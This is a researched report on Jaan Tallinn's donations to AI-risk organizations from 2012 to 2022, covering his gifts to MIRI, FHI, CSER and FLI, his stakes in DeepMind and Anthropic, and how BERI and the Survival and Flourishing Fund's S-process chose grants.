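# Jaan Tallinn's funding of AI-risk organizations, 2012 to 2022

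## Who Jaan Tallinn is and how he explained his giving

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and became one of the first wealthy donors to organizations working on existential risk from artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between 2012 and 2022, his giving grew from gifts to a few institutes into an organized operation with outside assessors, which ran first through a US charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and from 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn also bought shares in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. Press reports often combine these investments with his gifts, but the two should be counted separately because investments, unlike most gifts, can earn him a profit.

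### Skype, cryptocurrency and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Tallinn studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and then ran a video-game company. The World Economic Forum's profile *Jaan Tallinn* describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and of Kazaa, an earlier program for sharing files directly between users' computers; newspapers usually call him a "co-founder". Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, from the winter of 2018, says he sold his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, from 2023, puts the sale in 2009, which is still before the period this report covers.

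Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that by 2020 Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and cited another publication's estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. Tallinn said he made one gift in coins because converting them to cash first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. The dollar value of such a gift depends on the day it is calculated.

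The Estonian business daily Äripäev, in its radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, put Tallinn's fortune above €10 billion in 2026, most of it in Anthropic shares. Most of the rise to that level came after the donations he made through 2022.

In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines smarter than people would end human civilization as we know it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, names Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as two prominent researchers of the 2000s, when speculation about the far future gave way to more formal work. Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them and put them in order, and spent most of a year reading. The program also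 cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying, Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold in April 2026. The two met near San Francisco airport in March 2009 and talked for four hours, after which Tallinn wrote a first, small check to Yudkowsky's institute.

Kahn instead writes that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry about AI. This can't be right, because Tallinn was already worried before DeepMind was founded in 2010.

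### The argument that persuaded him

Tallinn gives the most credit to the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. If people built a machine that outdid the cleverest human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, it could design a better machine than its makers could. That machine could design its own successor, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Building the first such machine would not guarantee an explosion. If the speed of improvement rises in proportion to ability, growth is exponential, but if the remaining problems get harder faster than the machine gets better at them, progress slows down. The danger also depends on a further premise, that a very capable system with a badly specified goal would harm people while pursuing it. In Bostrom's well-known illustration,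 a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies.

In 2018 Tallinn still found the argument sound, though he also considered others plausible. He described a way of testing arguments that he had taken from programming, which was to look for a bug and, if he found none, assign the idea some probability. One rival idea that had passed this test was that current methods might produce systems at or above human level that do not understand their own workings. In that case there would be no sudden takeoff in a laboratory, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet and the world would become unstable. He said he missed the days when there was a single crisp story of what might go wrong.

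Accounts of Tallinn's early giving repeatedly mention four institutes. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford and which closed in 2024, studied large-scale risks and ways to confine an advanced AI or switch it off. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn founded with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, studies AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, which he also co-founded, funds research and campaigns for rules on AI through open letters and work with legislators.

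These organizations study more than AI, but Tallinn was mostly interested in AI. He told Popular Science that CSER's other topics were "gateway drugs", and that people who came for climate change would stay for superintelligence. His gifts to CSER would therefore be classified differently depending on whether they are sorted by the recipient's work or by his own purpose in giving.

### What he said in 2018

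Tallinn gave his fullest early account of how he gave money in a 2018 onstage interview in San Francisco at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He said that for about ten years he had tried to cultivate diversity among the groups working on existential risk. When he saw smart people who shared the aim, he gave them some seed money. If they stuck around, grew and became productive, he gave more. He had supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects this way. Popular Science counted 11 organizations that same year, each with its own approach to AI safety.

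This rule for giving is easy to apply, and it suits a field in which nobody can yet measure results, because the donor learns from the first payment. But it depends almost entirely on who counts as capable and what counts as productive, and Tallinn defined neither. A research group can survive and hire for years without reducing any risk, and the rule as he stated it would reward that group too. He didn't claim special insight here. When asked where other donors should give, he first mentioned BERI and then referred them to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, saying its advice was better than anything he could add.

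In 2017 Tallinn began to give on a larger scale, with BERI's help. He explained, half as a joke, that he thought the human economy quite likely would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. Money would then be worthless, so a donor who takes this possibility seriously should spend sooner rather than let a fortune grow. He acknowledged that the economy might survive.

The argument gives a reason to give quickly, but not to prefer any particular recipient, and it can fail if there are too few good recipients. Tallinn more or less conceded this in 2025, when a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, asked about his plan for the endgame. He had none, and replied that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on.

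Besides money, Tallinn in these years lent his reputation for practical competence, earned by building Skype, to arguments that most respectable people found too strange to discuss. Price, for example, had heard the case for existential risk many times, and wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take it seriously when someone with Tallinn's record in software did. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that his early strategy had been almost entirely to support the few niche groups that existed and to build wider awareness, especially in academia, which is why he helped start CSER and then FLI.

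He also said in 2018 that he supported nonprofits almost exclusively. He again gave a reason from computer science, that a system optimizing for two targets will not do best on either, so an organization pursuing both profit and the good of the world must trade one against the other. He applied this to companies trying to build AI with the full range of human abilities. They usually pitched a plan to do fundamental research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, and he thought this almost never worked.

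Some people who worried about AI disagreed with his priorities. Popular Science reported the objection that it was too early to plan restraints for a superintelligence that nobody yet understood. Terah Lyons, then head of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits concerned with the technology, argued for working on near-term problems such as biased algorithms, while granting that some of them were early forms of the long-term problems. Tallinn answered that superintelligence brings dangers of its own. His giving wasn't quite limited to those dangers, and included one odd gift to a company.

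### Shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on the London company's board; Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Dario Amodei and others had founded the company after leaving OpenAI. Semafor reported that he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. These investments were not philanthropy and don't belong in a total of his gifts. Reports disagree about whether he funded OpenAI. Kahn lists him among its early backers, but Semafor, which interviewed him in some detail about this history, reported that he offered to fund its safety research and in the end contributed nothing. Semafor's version looks more reliable.

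Tallinn told Hsu in an earlier interview that he invested in companies whose product he feared because he wanted a voice in them and wanted to displace investors who did not care about the danger. He also said that he tried not to speed the companies up, and so was always a small investor.

The displacement argument depends on whether other investors would have filled the round without Tallinn. If they would have, his money adds nothing to the company's budget and only gives it a shareholder who is more worried about AI, though the displaced investor may still fund a competitor. If they would not have, his money increases the company's budget. That possibility is hardest to rule out when he leads a new company's first big round, which is also hard to reconcile with always being a small investor. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reported that Tallinn got in touch as soon as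 he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Forbes article, describes Amodei looking for investors in early 2021 and turning to Tallinn among others, which fits the displacement argument better.

Tallinn chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who had moved to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. When Hsu asked whether he visited the company to tell Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. In April 2026 Hsu asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Tallinn said he had not directly, and that each stakeholder had less say as the company had grown. His answers give little evidence that he influenced Anthropic, and he had more reason than anyone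 to notice any influence.

The argument against Tallinn's investments is that they speed up the AI development he wants slowed. A new company needs capital, then talent, then a product to show, and its rivals respond by moving faster. Tallinn has made much of this argument himself. He told Semafor that he had been of two minds about Anthropic, since a safety-focused company was welcome but "this is proliferation". He told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had for a while hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. According to Tallinn, this plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. He was perhaps not intending to say so, but his account implies that Anthropic helped to spoil DeepMind's safety plan, and he had backed both companies.

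On the other side, he has called Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he has seen, and he said in 2023 that it could have released its chatbot Claude well before it did. He regarded the Mythos delay as the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. A careful company at the front may also do more good than one that drops out, because the race would go on without it. Which effect is larger depends on how Anthropic would have fared without Tallinn, which interviews can't establish.

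Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed," after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign FLI's call for a six-month pause. He was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems. By December 2026 he wanted a moratorium on training, with existing models staying in use. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reported this from his interview with the BBC, and also noted the suspicion that the industry's calls for rules protect the leading firms and that its dire predictions serve as advertising. Either complaint fits Tallinn poorly because he is an investor asking for a halt to training, though he owns shares in one of the leading firms.

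The concern about speeding up AI development also applies to Tallinn's donations. He told Hsu that safety research had turned out to be double-edged, because companies immediately used nearly every advance in it to make their systems more capable. If that is right, funding only nonprofits is a weaker safeguard against speeding up AI than the 2018 interview suggested.

Tallinn also donated to a business in which he held shares. His investment firm owned just under 9% of Faculty, a London AI company, and in January 2018 and March 2020 he gave the company cryptocurrency for research on making present-day systems fair and explainable. Kahn found in Faculty's filings that the gifts were 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins, worth about $316,000. Tallinn defended paying for this near-term work by arguing that the same transparency would make a smarter-than-human system safer to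 deploy.

### Where the collaborators were

Tallinn's rules of thumb don't explain why so much of his money went to a few places. In the same 2025 LessWrong discussion, someone asked why a European did so much of his giving in the United States. Tallinn said it was mostly because the options there were better, and partly because of path dependence. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at FHI in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. This points to a weakness in his seed-money rule, because a donor who backs capable people will choose from those he meets, and Tallinn met them through Yudkowsky's circle.

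Tallinn's statements are good evidence of his motives and habits, especially when he made them before he knew how things would turn out. For example, he expressed a preference for nonprofits three years before the Anthropic round. His statements cannot establish what the grants achieved, and they contain almost no information about amounts. The 2018 interview gives no dollar figure for any gift. Records could show whether he followed his seed-money rule. If he did, first gifts should be small, later gifts to the same recipients should be larger, and some recipients should disappear after one payment. That last group will be the hardest to find, since organizations that folded early rarely left a donor list.

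## Early gifts in the records of recipients and the press

Of Tallinn's gifts to the four early institutes, those to MIRI are the easiest to check against his rule of starting small and giving more to groups that last, because MIRI publicized its fundraising drives and named the large donors behind them. His first gift, after the 2009 meeting with Yudkowsky, was $5,000, according to Popular Science. By the end of 2010 he was one of two people underwriting the institute's winter appeal. CSER doesn't fit the rule, since Tallinn helped found it and gave a large sum at the start.

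### MIRI and the million-dollar figure

Most of MIRI's early notices announce matching challenges, in which a few large donors promise to match what others give before a deadline, dollar for dollar, up to a fixed total. In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile-software startup, offered $125,000 in matching funds to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Tallinn wrote that machines would overtake humans this century and that there would be only one chance to get the transition right. He had found no organization on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the Institute did, so "it's worth following them across 10 time zones". FHI was already working in Oxford, so his statement is better read as a fundraising testimonial than as a survey of the field.

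MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) records that other donors gave the full $125,000 by January 2011 and that the drive raised $250,000 for that year's operations. Both posts use the later name MIRI, so someone has edited them since publication.

Tallinn then contributed to pooled funds for three of MIRI's summer fundraisers. MIRI named the contributors in footnotes to *Summer Challenge* (2012), *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) and *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014), but did not say how much each gave.

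| Drive | Matching pool | Who supplied the pool | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | Tallinn, Edwin Evans | Operations in 2011 |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev, Brandon Reinhart | Research and the annual Singularity Summit |
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall, Alexei Andreev | Research |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | Tallinn, Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall | Research |

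The four pools total $675,000. Tallinn's share was certainly lower, but how much lower is hard to work out. The lifetime totals that MIRI later published for Kagan, Andreev and Reinhart come to about $148,000, so those three could have supplied nearly all of the 2012 pool. They probably didn't, because Andreev also paid into two other pools.

The widely circulated online claim that Tallinn has given MIRI over $1 million since 2015 comes from a misreading of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list that put him at $1,085,447 in November 2021. The list had a section for active supporters, people who had given at least $500 in 2015 or later, but the amounts beside their names covered every year, so Tallinn's total goes back to the first $5,000. The totals also include "matching funds leveraged", which MIRI does not define. The phrase probably means money that a person's gift drew from somebody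 else, such as an employer, in which case part of the total may not be Tallinn's.

Other published totals help a little with the timing. An undated author biography on HuffPost UK, which mentions FLI and so dates from 2014 or later, gives $364,000. Popular Science reported more than $600,000 in the winter of 2018. If the magazine and MIRI were counting the same things, more than $400,000 of the 2021 total arrived in the three years after the article. By April 2026, MIRI's later version of the list showed $1,631,447 for Tallinn. It gives no dates for the increase of $546,000, some or all of which may have come after 2022.

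The list has a separate entry for BERI, at $1,101,000 in 2021. BERI at first made grants with Tallinn's money, so the amount listed under his name leaves out some of his funding.

### FHI and CSER

The best available figure for FHI again comes from Popular Science, which reported that Tallinn had given more than $310,000 by the winter of 2018. The magazine did not say when he gave the money or for what purpose. It quoted Tallinn calling FHI "the most interesting place in the universe". Kahn later described him as a prominent donor to the institute but did not give a sum.

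The usual figure for the founding gift to CSER, about $200,000, goes back to the same Popular Science article, which printed "close to $200,000" in the magazine's winter 2018 issue. Some later accounts instead cite a Guardian profile from March 2019. Popular Science did not name a source for the number, but its reporter had spent time in Cambridge with Tallinn and CSER's executive director, and either could have supplied it. The recipients confirm the gift without giving an amount. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a "generous donation" from Tallinn with setting up the centre, and CSER's acting manager also used the word "generous" in 2013.

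The manager's post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, is more useful on how the money was spent. Tallinn, Price and Rees had announced CSER in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. About nine months later, a Cambridge humanities centre had agreed to host it, and Tallinn's gift was paying for lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time to write grant applications. The gift also paid FHI for part of the manager's time, and FHI used that money to hire part-time help. A small part of the CSER gift therefore went to FHI in Oxford, but it would not appear in a total of Tallinn's support for FHI.

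CSER did not yet have a research programme. To start one, it had applied to the European Research Council, a public funder of science, for enough money to run a research team for five years. The application passed two rounds but failed in the last. When CSER announced this, it also named two new sponsors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. They would pay for the coming year's workshops, lectures, fundraising and publicity, much the same activities that Tallinn had been funding.

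### FLI, and Elon Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in 2014. In an early description of itself, FLI thanked Tallinn and Wage for seed funding but gave no amount. A Spanish startup directory copied this description in its entry *Future of Life Institute*. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI thanked Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" its first conference, a meeting of 79 people in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

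FLI didn't publish the conference's cost in the report, but the figures there allow a rough estimate. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 5% of it on conferences, mainly this one. That is about $145,000, and Tallinn's gift was probably somewhat smaller. The gift could have been larger if FLI paid some of the bills in 2014, which is quite possible because the meeting was at the very start of January.

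Elon Musk's $10 million was separate from Tallinn and Wage's gift to FLI and had a different purpose. Musk announced it in connection with the conference, and it went into a programme of research grants, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed. About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, and in July 2015 FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. The gifts are easy to confuse because FLI has called both "seed funding". It uses the phrase on its current *Finances* page for Musk's contribution to the grant programme, but used it in its early self-description for what Tallinn and Wage gave to the institute itself.

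Tallinn's early donations also look small next to Musk's gift. FLI recommended $1.5 million for Bostrom at Oxford to set up a strategic research center on AI, nearly five times what Tallinn had reportedly given FHI by 2018. It recommended another $250,000 for MIRI's work on aligning a superintelligence with human interests. Both grants went to institutes that Tallinn had supported for years, through a programme he had not funded.

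### A company's accounts

Of Tallinn's early gifts, the two in cryptocurrency to Faculty are the most precisely documented, because UK companies must file accounts. The ether he gave in January 2018 was worth about $434,000, more than the $310,000 that Popular Science reported he had given FHI in total up to 2018. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Kahn that the money had helped the company hire several specialists in AI safety. Because their work concerned present-day harms, any total for existential risk that includes these gifts needs a note saying so.

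Faculty sold about $144,000 worth of ether in the year to March 2020 and kept most of the coins. Its accountants recorded them as an intangible asset, so its accounts would reflect a fall in their price but not a rise. Bitcoin's price rose steeply between March 2020, when Tallinn made his second gift of 50 bitcoins, and Kahn's article that November, so that gift may have been worth far more to Faculty than its filings suggest.

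Faculty may also have been closer to Tallinn's usual circle than it looks. FLI's 2015 report mentions a Marc Warner among the institute's people, who had worked with CSER on an event in London. He is apparently the same Marc Warner as the one at Faculty.

### How much is missing

Popular Science reported amounts for MIRI, FHI and CSER that total a little over $1.1 million across about nine years. The Puerto Rico conference and the first Faculty gift might bring the total to $1.7 million. FLI's 2015 grant round was about $7 million, roughly four times as much. This comparison is partial because it leaves out whatever universities, companies and other donors were spending on AI safety at the time.

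The true total for Tallinn is higher, though it's hard to guess by how much. Popular Science gave amounts for only three of the 11 organizations it counted. US private foundations must publish their grants, but individuals don't have to publish their gifts, and US charities can leave donors' names out of the public copies of their tax returns. The recipient therefore decides what to disclose, with the donor's agreement. MIRI lists only people who gave at least $5,000 and "wish to be recognized". MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* includes two anonymous cryptocurrency investors among those who gave $500,000 or more. Tallinn let MIRI use his name, but he may not have let every recipient do so, or for every gift.

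Running totals also leave out the dates of gifts, which makes it impossible to compile a year-by-year series of Tallinn's giving before 2019 from these sources. Dates are missing for better-known donors too. The foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave MIRI $1,627,000, and the independent *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* still lists the date of Thiel's big donation as an unanswered question.

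### Whether the institutes needed the money

Tallinn's early gifts are weak evidence that these institutes would not exist without him, because another donor might have funded them, perhaps a year later or on a smaller scale.

MIRI could evidently raise money in seasons when Tallinn did not give, because other donors often did. Between the summer drives of 2012 and 2013, both of which Tallinn supported, the institute ran a winter drive with a matching pool of $115,000. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), eight donors supplied the pool, and Tallinn was not one of them. It was smaller than the pools of the summers before and after, and his absence may be part of the reason. The next winter, Thiel alone matched donations, and MIRI announced that he would add three dollars for every dollar from new large donors. Matching gifts add another uncertainty, because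 if Tallinn would have given his share whether or not others responded, the match only changed how MIRI advertised the money.

The case that Tallinn's money was decisive is stronger for CSER. The centre had a famous astronomer, a Cambridge chair and considerable press attention, but it had no long-term funding, and its big European application failed. Without Tallinn, CSER might have had no paid staff to look for other money. But Wage and Elenowitz were willing to fund similar work soon afterwards. They may have come forward only because CSER was already running, and CSER did describe them as building on Tallinn's gift. His money could therefore have been decisive, or it could have saved the centre a slow first year.

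Of Tallinn's early gifts, the one to FLI may have had the largest effect. FLI counted Musk's $10 million donation among the three big results of the Puerto Rico conference. If the conference led to that donation, Tallinn's gift of perhaps $145,000 brought in about seventy times as much. But Musk had already warned about AI in public during 2014 and might have given anyway. If Tallinn had turned the organizers down, they could also have asked Wage, who by then had given to both CSER and FLI.

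## How BERI and then the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to choose the grants

In December 2017 Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program, more than three times the total of his earlier gifts with published amounts. BERI was then ten months old, and its founder, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, had not set it up to make grants.

### A support charity takes on grants

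BERI began by helping researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), a note on an early grant, describes it as a nonprofit outside any university, so that it could help several organizations and move faster than a university. Critch had asked for $50,000. The fund, which pools gifts from donors in effective altruism, had only $14,838 to give, and other sources supplied the rest. In its funding proposal that year, BERI (2017) described hiring contractors and part-time workers to do odd jobs for research groups. Open Philanthropy gave it $403,890 in July, partly for its own staff and partly for this kind of help to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley.

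The grants program followed in September 2017. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws mostly on BERI's blog, lists these grants up to March 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
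| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | |
| January 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt version of the forum |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

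The September grants came before Tallinn's $5 million, and the timeline lists no donor for them. He may have funded them, but they don't belong in a count of his giving. The $800,000 is much more likely to be his, because BERI's only other listed donations that December were two of $100,000 each, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

The recipients' own records do not show whose money BERI was passing on. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), for example, thanks BERI only as one of the largest donors to a fundraiser that brought in $2.5 million from 341 people and organizations. BERI's two listed grants to MIRI total $200,000, less than a fifth of the BERI total on MIRI's 2021 donor list, so most of BERI's support probably came after March 2018.

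The choices reflect Critch's past. He had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and received $1 million of the $1,375,000 in the table. Together, it and MIRI, his former employer, received 87% of the total. These ties don't make the grants bad, but both organizations already belonged to Tallinn's Bay Area circle, so giving through BERI did little to widen his choice of recipients in these months.

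In January 2018, BERI incorporated a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to create more oversight of its grantmaking. The timeline's editor asked in a bracketed note how the fund would do this, which seems a reasonable question.

### The 2019 hand-off

BERI gave up most of this work after two years. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, posted BERI's notice on 27 August. BERI planned for one or more separate teams or processes to take over making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations. Critch would oversee the change and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept the grants to individuals that were part of its university collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn for money to repeat the open competition for individuals it had held in autumn 2018.

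The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over most of the grantmaking. Critch established SFF too, with Tallinn's support, and remained the adviser. According to its website, SFF's first money came from a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received it from Tallinn. Anyone adding up Tallinn's giving could easily count that $2 million twice, once as a gift to BERI and once as grants from SFF.

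In SFF's two rounds of 2019, all the grants came from its own donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after giving the money. For the first half of 2020, the grant list also includes Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as donors, and by 2021 SFF's account no longer appears. SFF now calls itself a "virtual fund." It collects applications and organizes their assessment, and the donors pay for the grants. This change probably gave Tallinn more control than he had with BERI, because he no longer had to give the money before seeing the recommendations.

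BERI, run by Sawyer Bernath from 2020, went back to supporting university groups and began applying for the kind of grant it used to make. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF's method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), uses several assessors and doesn't ask them to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes a round with six assessors, or recommenders, and three funders: Tallinn, McCaleb and SFF itself. A round goes roughly like this:

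1. Organizations apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) asked for a budget, anonymous figures for staff pay, a plan for impact in one to three sentences, and a base amount that the applicant felt fairly confident of using. Applicants also had to state a minimum. If the process gave them less than that, the money went to others.
2. Each recommender enters a curve for an applicant: how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars it already has. Economists call this marginal value.
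3. Each funder enters the same kind of curve for the recommenders, to express how much money to entrust to each.
4. The software works out the grants that follow from all these curves, and can show how they would change if the funders trusted different people.
5. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
6. The funders make final adjustments, and remain free to depart from the result.

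The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) leaves out the rule for step 4. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the three recommenders it names, described the rule in a long account of that round. The software gives each recommender a virtual budget and takes turns on their behalf. On each turn, it allocates $1,000 from one recommender's budget to wherever the next dollar would do the most good according to that recommender's own curves. This continues until the money runs out.

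In a hypothetical example of this rule, recommenders A and B have equal weight and four $100,000 tranches to place among projects X, Y and Z. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third tranche to each project.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender A | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Recommender B | 2, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 | 8, 4, 0 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to X, a grant A values at 10. B then gives $100,000 to Y, a grant B values at 9. On the next turn, A values a second $100,000 for X at 6 and a second $100,000 for Y at 3, so A picks X again. B values a second $100,000 for Y at 5 and a first $100,000 for Z at 8, so B picks Z. X ends up with $200,000, and Y and Z get $100,000 each.

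If the funders averaged the scores instead, the averages would be 6, 3 and 1 for X, 8, 4 and 1 for Y, and 4, 2 and 0 for Z. The four highest are 8, 6, 4 and 4, so Y would get $200,000 and the others $100,000 each. Both recommenders like Y, while only A cares much about X. Taking turns favors a project that one recommender strongly supports. This matches SFF's description of its system as favoring things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that all of them are excited to fund.

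Taking turns leaves room for unusual projects, which a committee that funds only what everybody likes will tend to miss. It also avoids comparing one person's 10 with another's 9. If A multiplied every score by ten, averaging would give X and Y $200,000 each and leave Z with nothing. Under turn-taking the grants would stay the same, because only A's ranking determines where A's money goes.

The rule has a different weakness, though, which is that a recommender can gain by misreporting their values. Suppose B guesses that A will pay for Y and enters zero for it. A then gives to X, B to Z, A to Y, and B to Z again. Y still gets its $100,000, now from A, and B has moved $100,000 from X to Z. By B's real values, the total rises from 19 to 23. Mowshowitz saw this temptation in practice, since whoever funded a shared favorite had less left for other priorities. He thought the recommenders had mostly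 resisted it, although nothing in the rule required them to.

X also gets the same funding whether B thinks it mediocre or dangerous. If B could enter −20 for X's first tranche, averaging would give X nothing, but A would still fund it under turn-taking. In the 2020 round and the first half of 2021, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, which kept the grant off the published list but didn't stop the money. Mowshowitz's group unanimously gave up that veto in the second half of 2021, reasoning that a recommender who had it and didn't use it would seem to approve of everything on the list. If he had kept his veto, Mowshowitz would have used it against the AI Objectives Institute, which got $485,000 and whose work he considered harmful. SFF's announcement for that round doesn't include the passage about vetoes.

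### What a recommender saw

Mowshowitz wrote the fullest account by a recommender from these years. He was not neutral, because he disagreed deeply with effective altruism and thought its reputations and relationships had largely captured the round. But he also praised his fellow recommenders, which makes his complaints about the process easier to believe.

Tallinn picked the candidates for recommender, partly for variety of outlook, and chose the final group from them partly at random. The recommenders held four meetings of several hours each and also spent many hours on reading, research and calls with applicants. Some applicants got no real investigation, and usually only one recommender investigated each of the others, without spending many hours on it. Several received six- or seven-figure grants with what Mowshowitz called "remarkably little backing those decisions up". Because the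 recommenders had other jobs, they relied on their existing opinions of people. He suggested paying assistants to research every applicant beforehand.

Recommenders who are short of time favor applicants they know. Tallinn's old seed-money rule had the same bias. The six recommenders knew more people between them than he did alone, but they knew some of the same people. Most of the round's $9.6 million went to organizations with explicit effective-altruism branding in the titles of their applications. Mowshowitz brought in one outsider, Emergent Ventures India, after he realized that he was allowed to invite applications, and it received $115,000.

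The curves gave applicants a reason to ask for more. By default the software drew a straight line from the value of the first dollar, *v*, down to zero at the largest useful amount, *M*. After *x* dollars, the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*). A recommender who can get a value of *t* from a dollar elsewhere will stop at *x* = *M*(1 − *t*/*v*). If *v* is 10 and *t* is 4, the grant is 60% of *M*. An applicant that persuades the recommender it could use $400,000 gets $240,000, while one that says it needs only $200,000 gets $120,000, even though the first dollar does equal good in both. Recommenders could bend the line to correct for this, but Mowshowitz said they did not do so fully. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematics group that had made a reasonable request.

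SFF's form helped somewhat with this by separating the base request from an optional "ambitious" one, but it could do less about the incentives that follow a grant. An organization that saves a large grant may find donors less willing to give next time, so it has a reason to spend the money and grow. Some recommenders told recipients not to hurry, but Mowshowitz did not know whether that would work.

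He also wrote that each recommender, if given the round's whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it because each funded things the others would have left out. They judged applicants mostly as pass or fail, and the size of a grant then depended on how much the applicant could plausibly use. For the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, the recommenders' estimates of that amount differed, and the highest one set the grant. A large grant from this round is therefore weak evidence that the recommenders thought the recipient outstanding.

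### Critch's grant and the rules on conflicts

The grant hardest to reconcile with SFF's independence was for its founder's research. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $898,000 from Tallinn for general support of "Dr. Andrew Critch at CHAI, UC Berkeley". It was the fifth-largest grant of the round, and larger than the $779,000 Tallinn had given CHAI as a whole in the previous round. Critch had founded BERI, set up SFF and helped develop the S-process, and BERI had expected him to keep advising Tallinn. He also seems to have stayed close to SFF's daily operations, because the application form for the next round was created under his personal web domain, Acritch.com.

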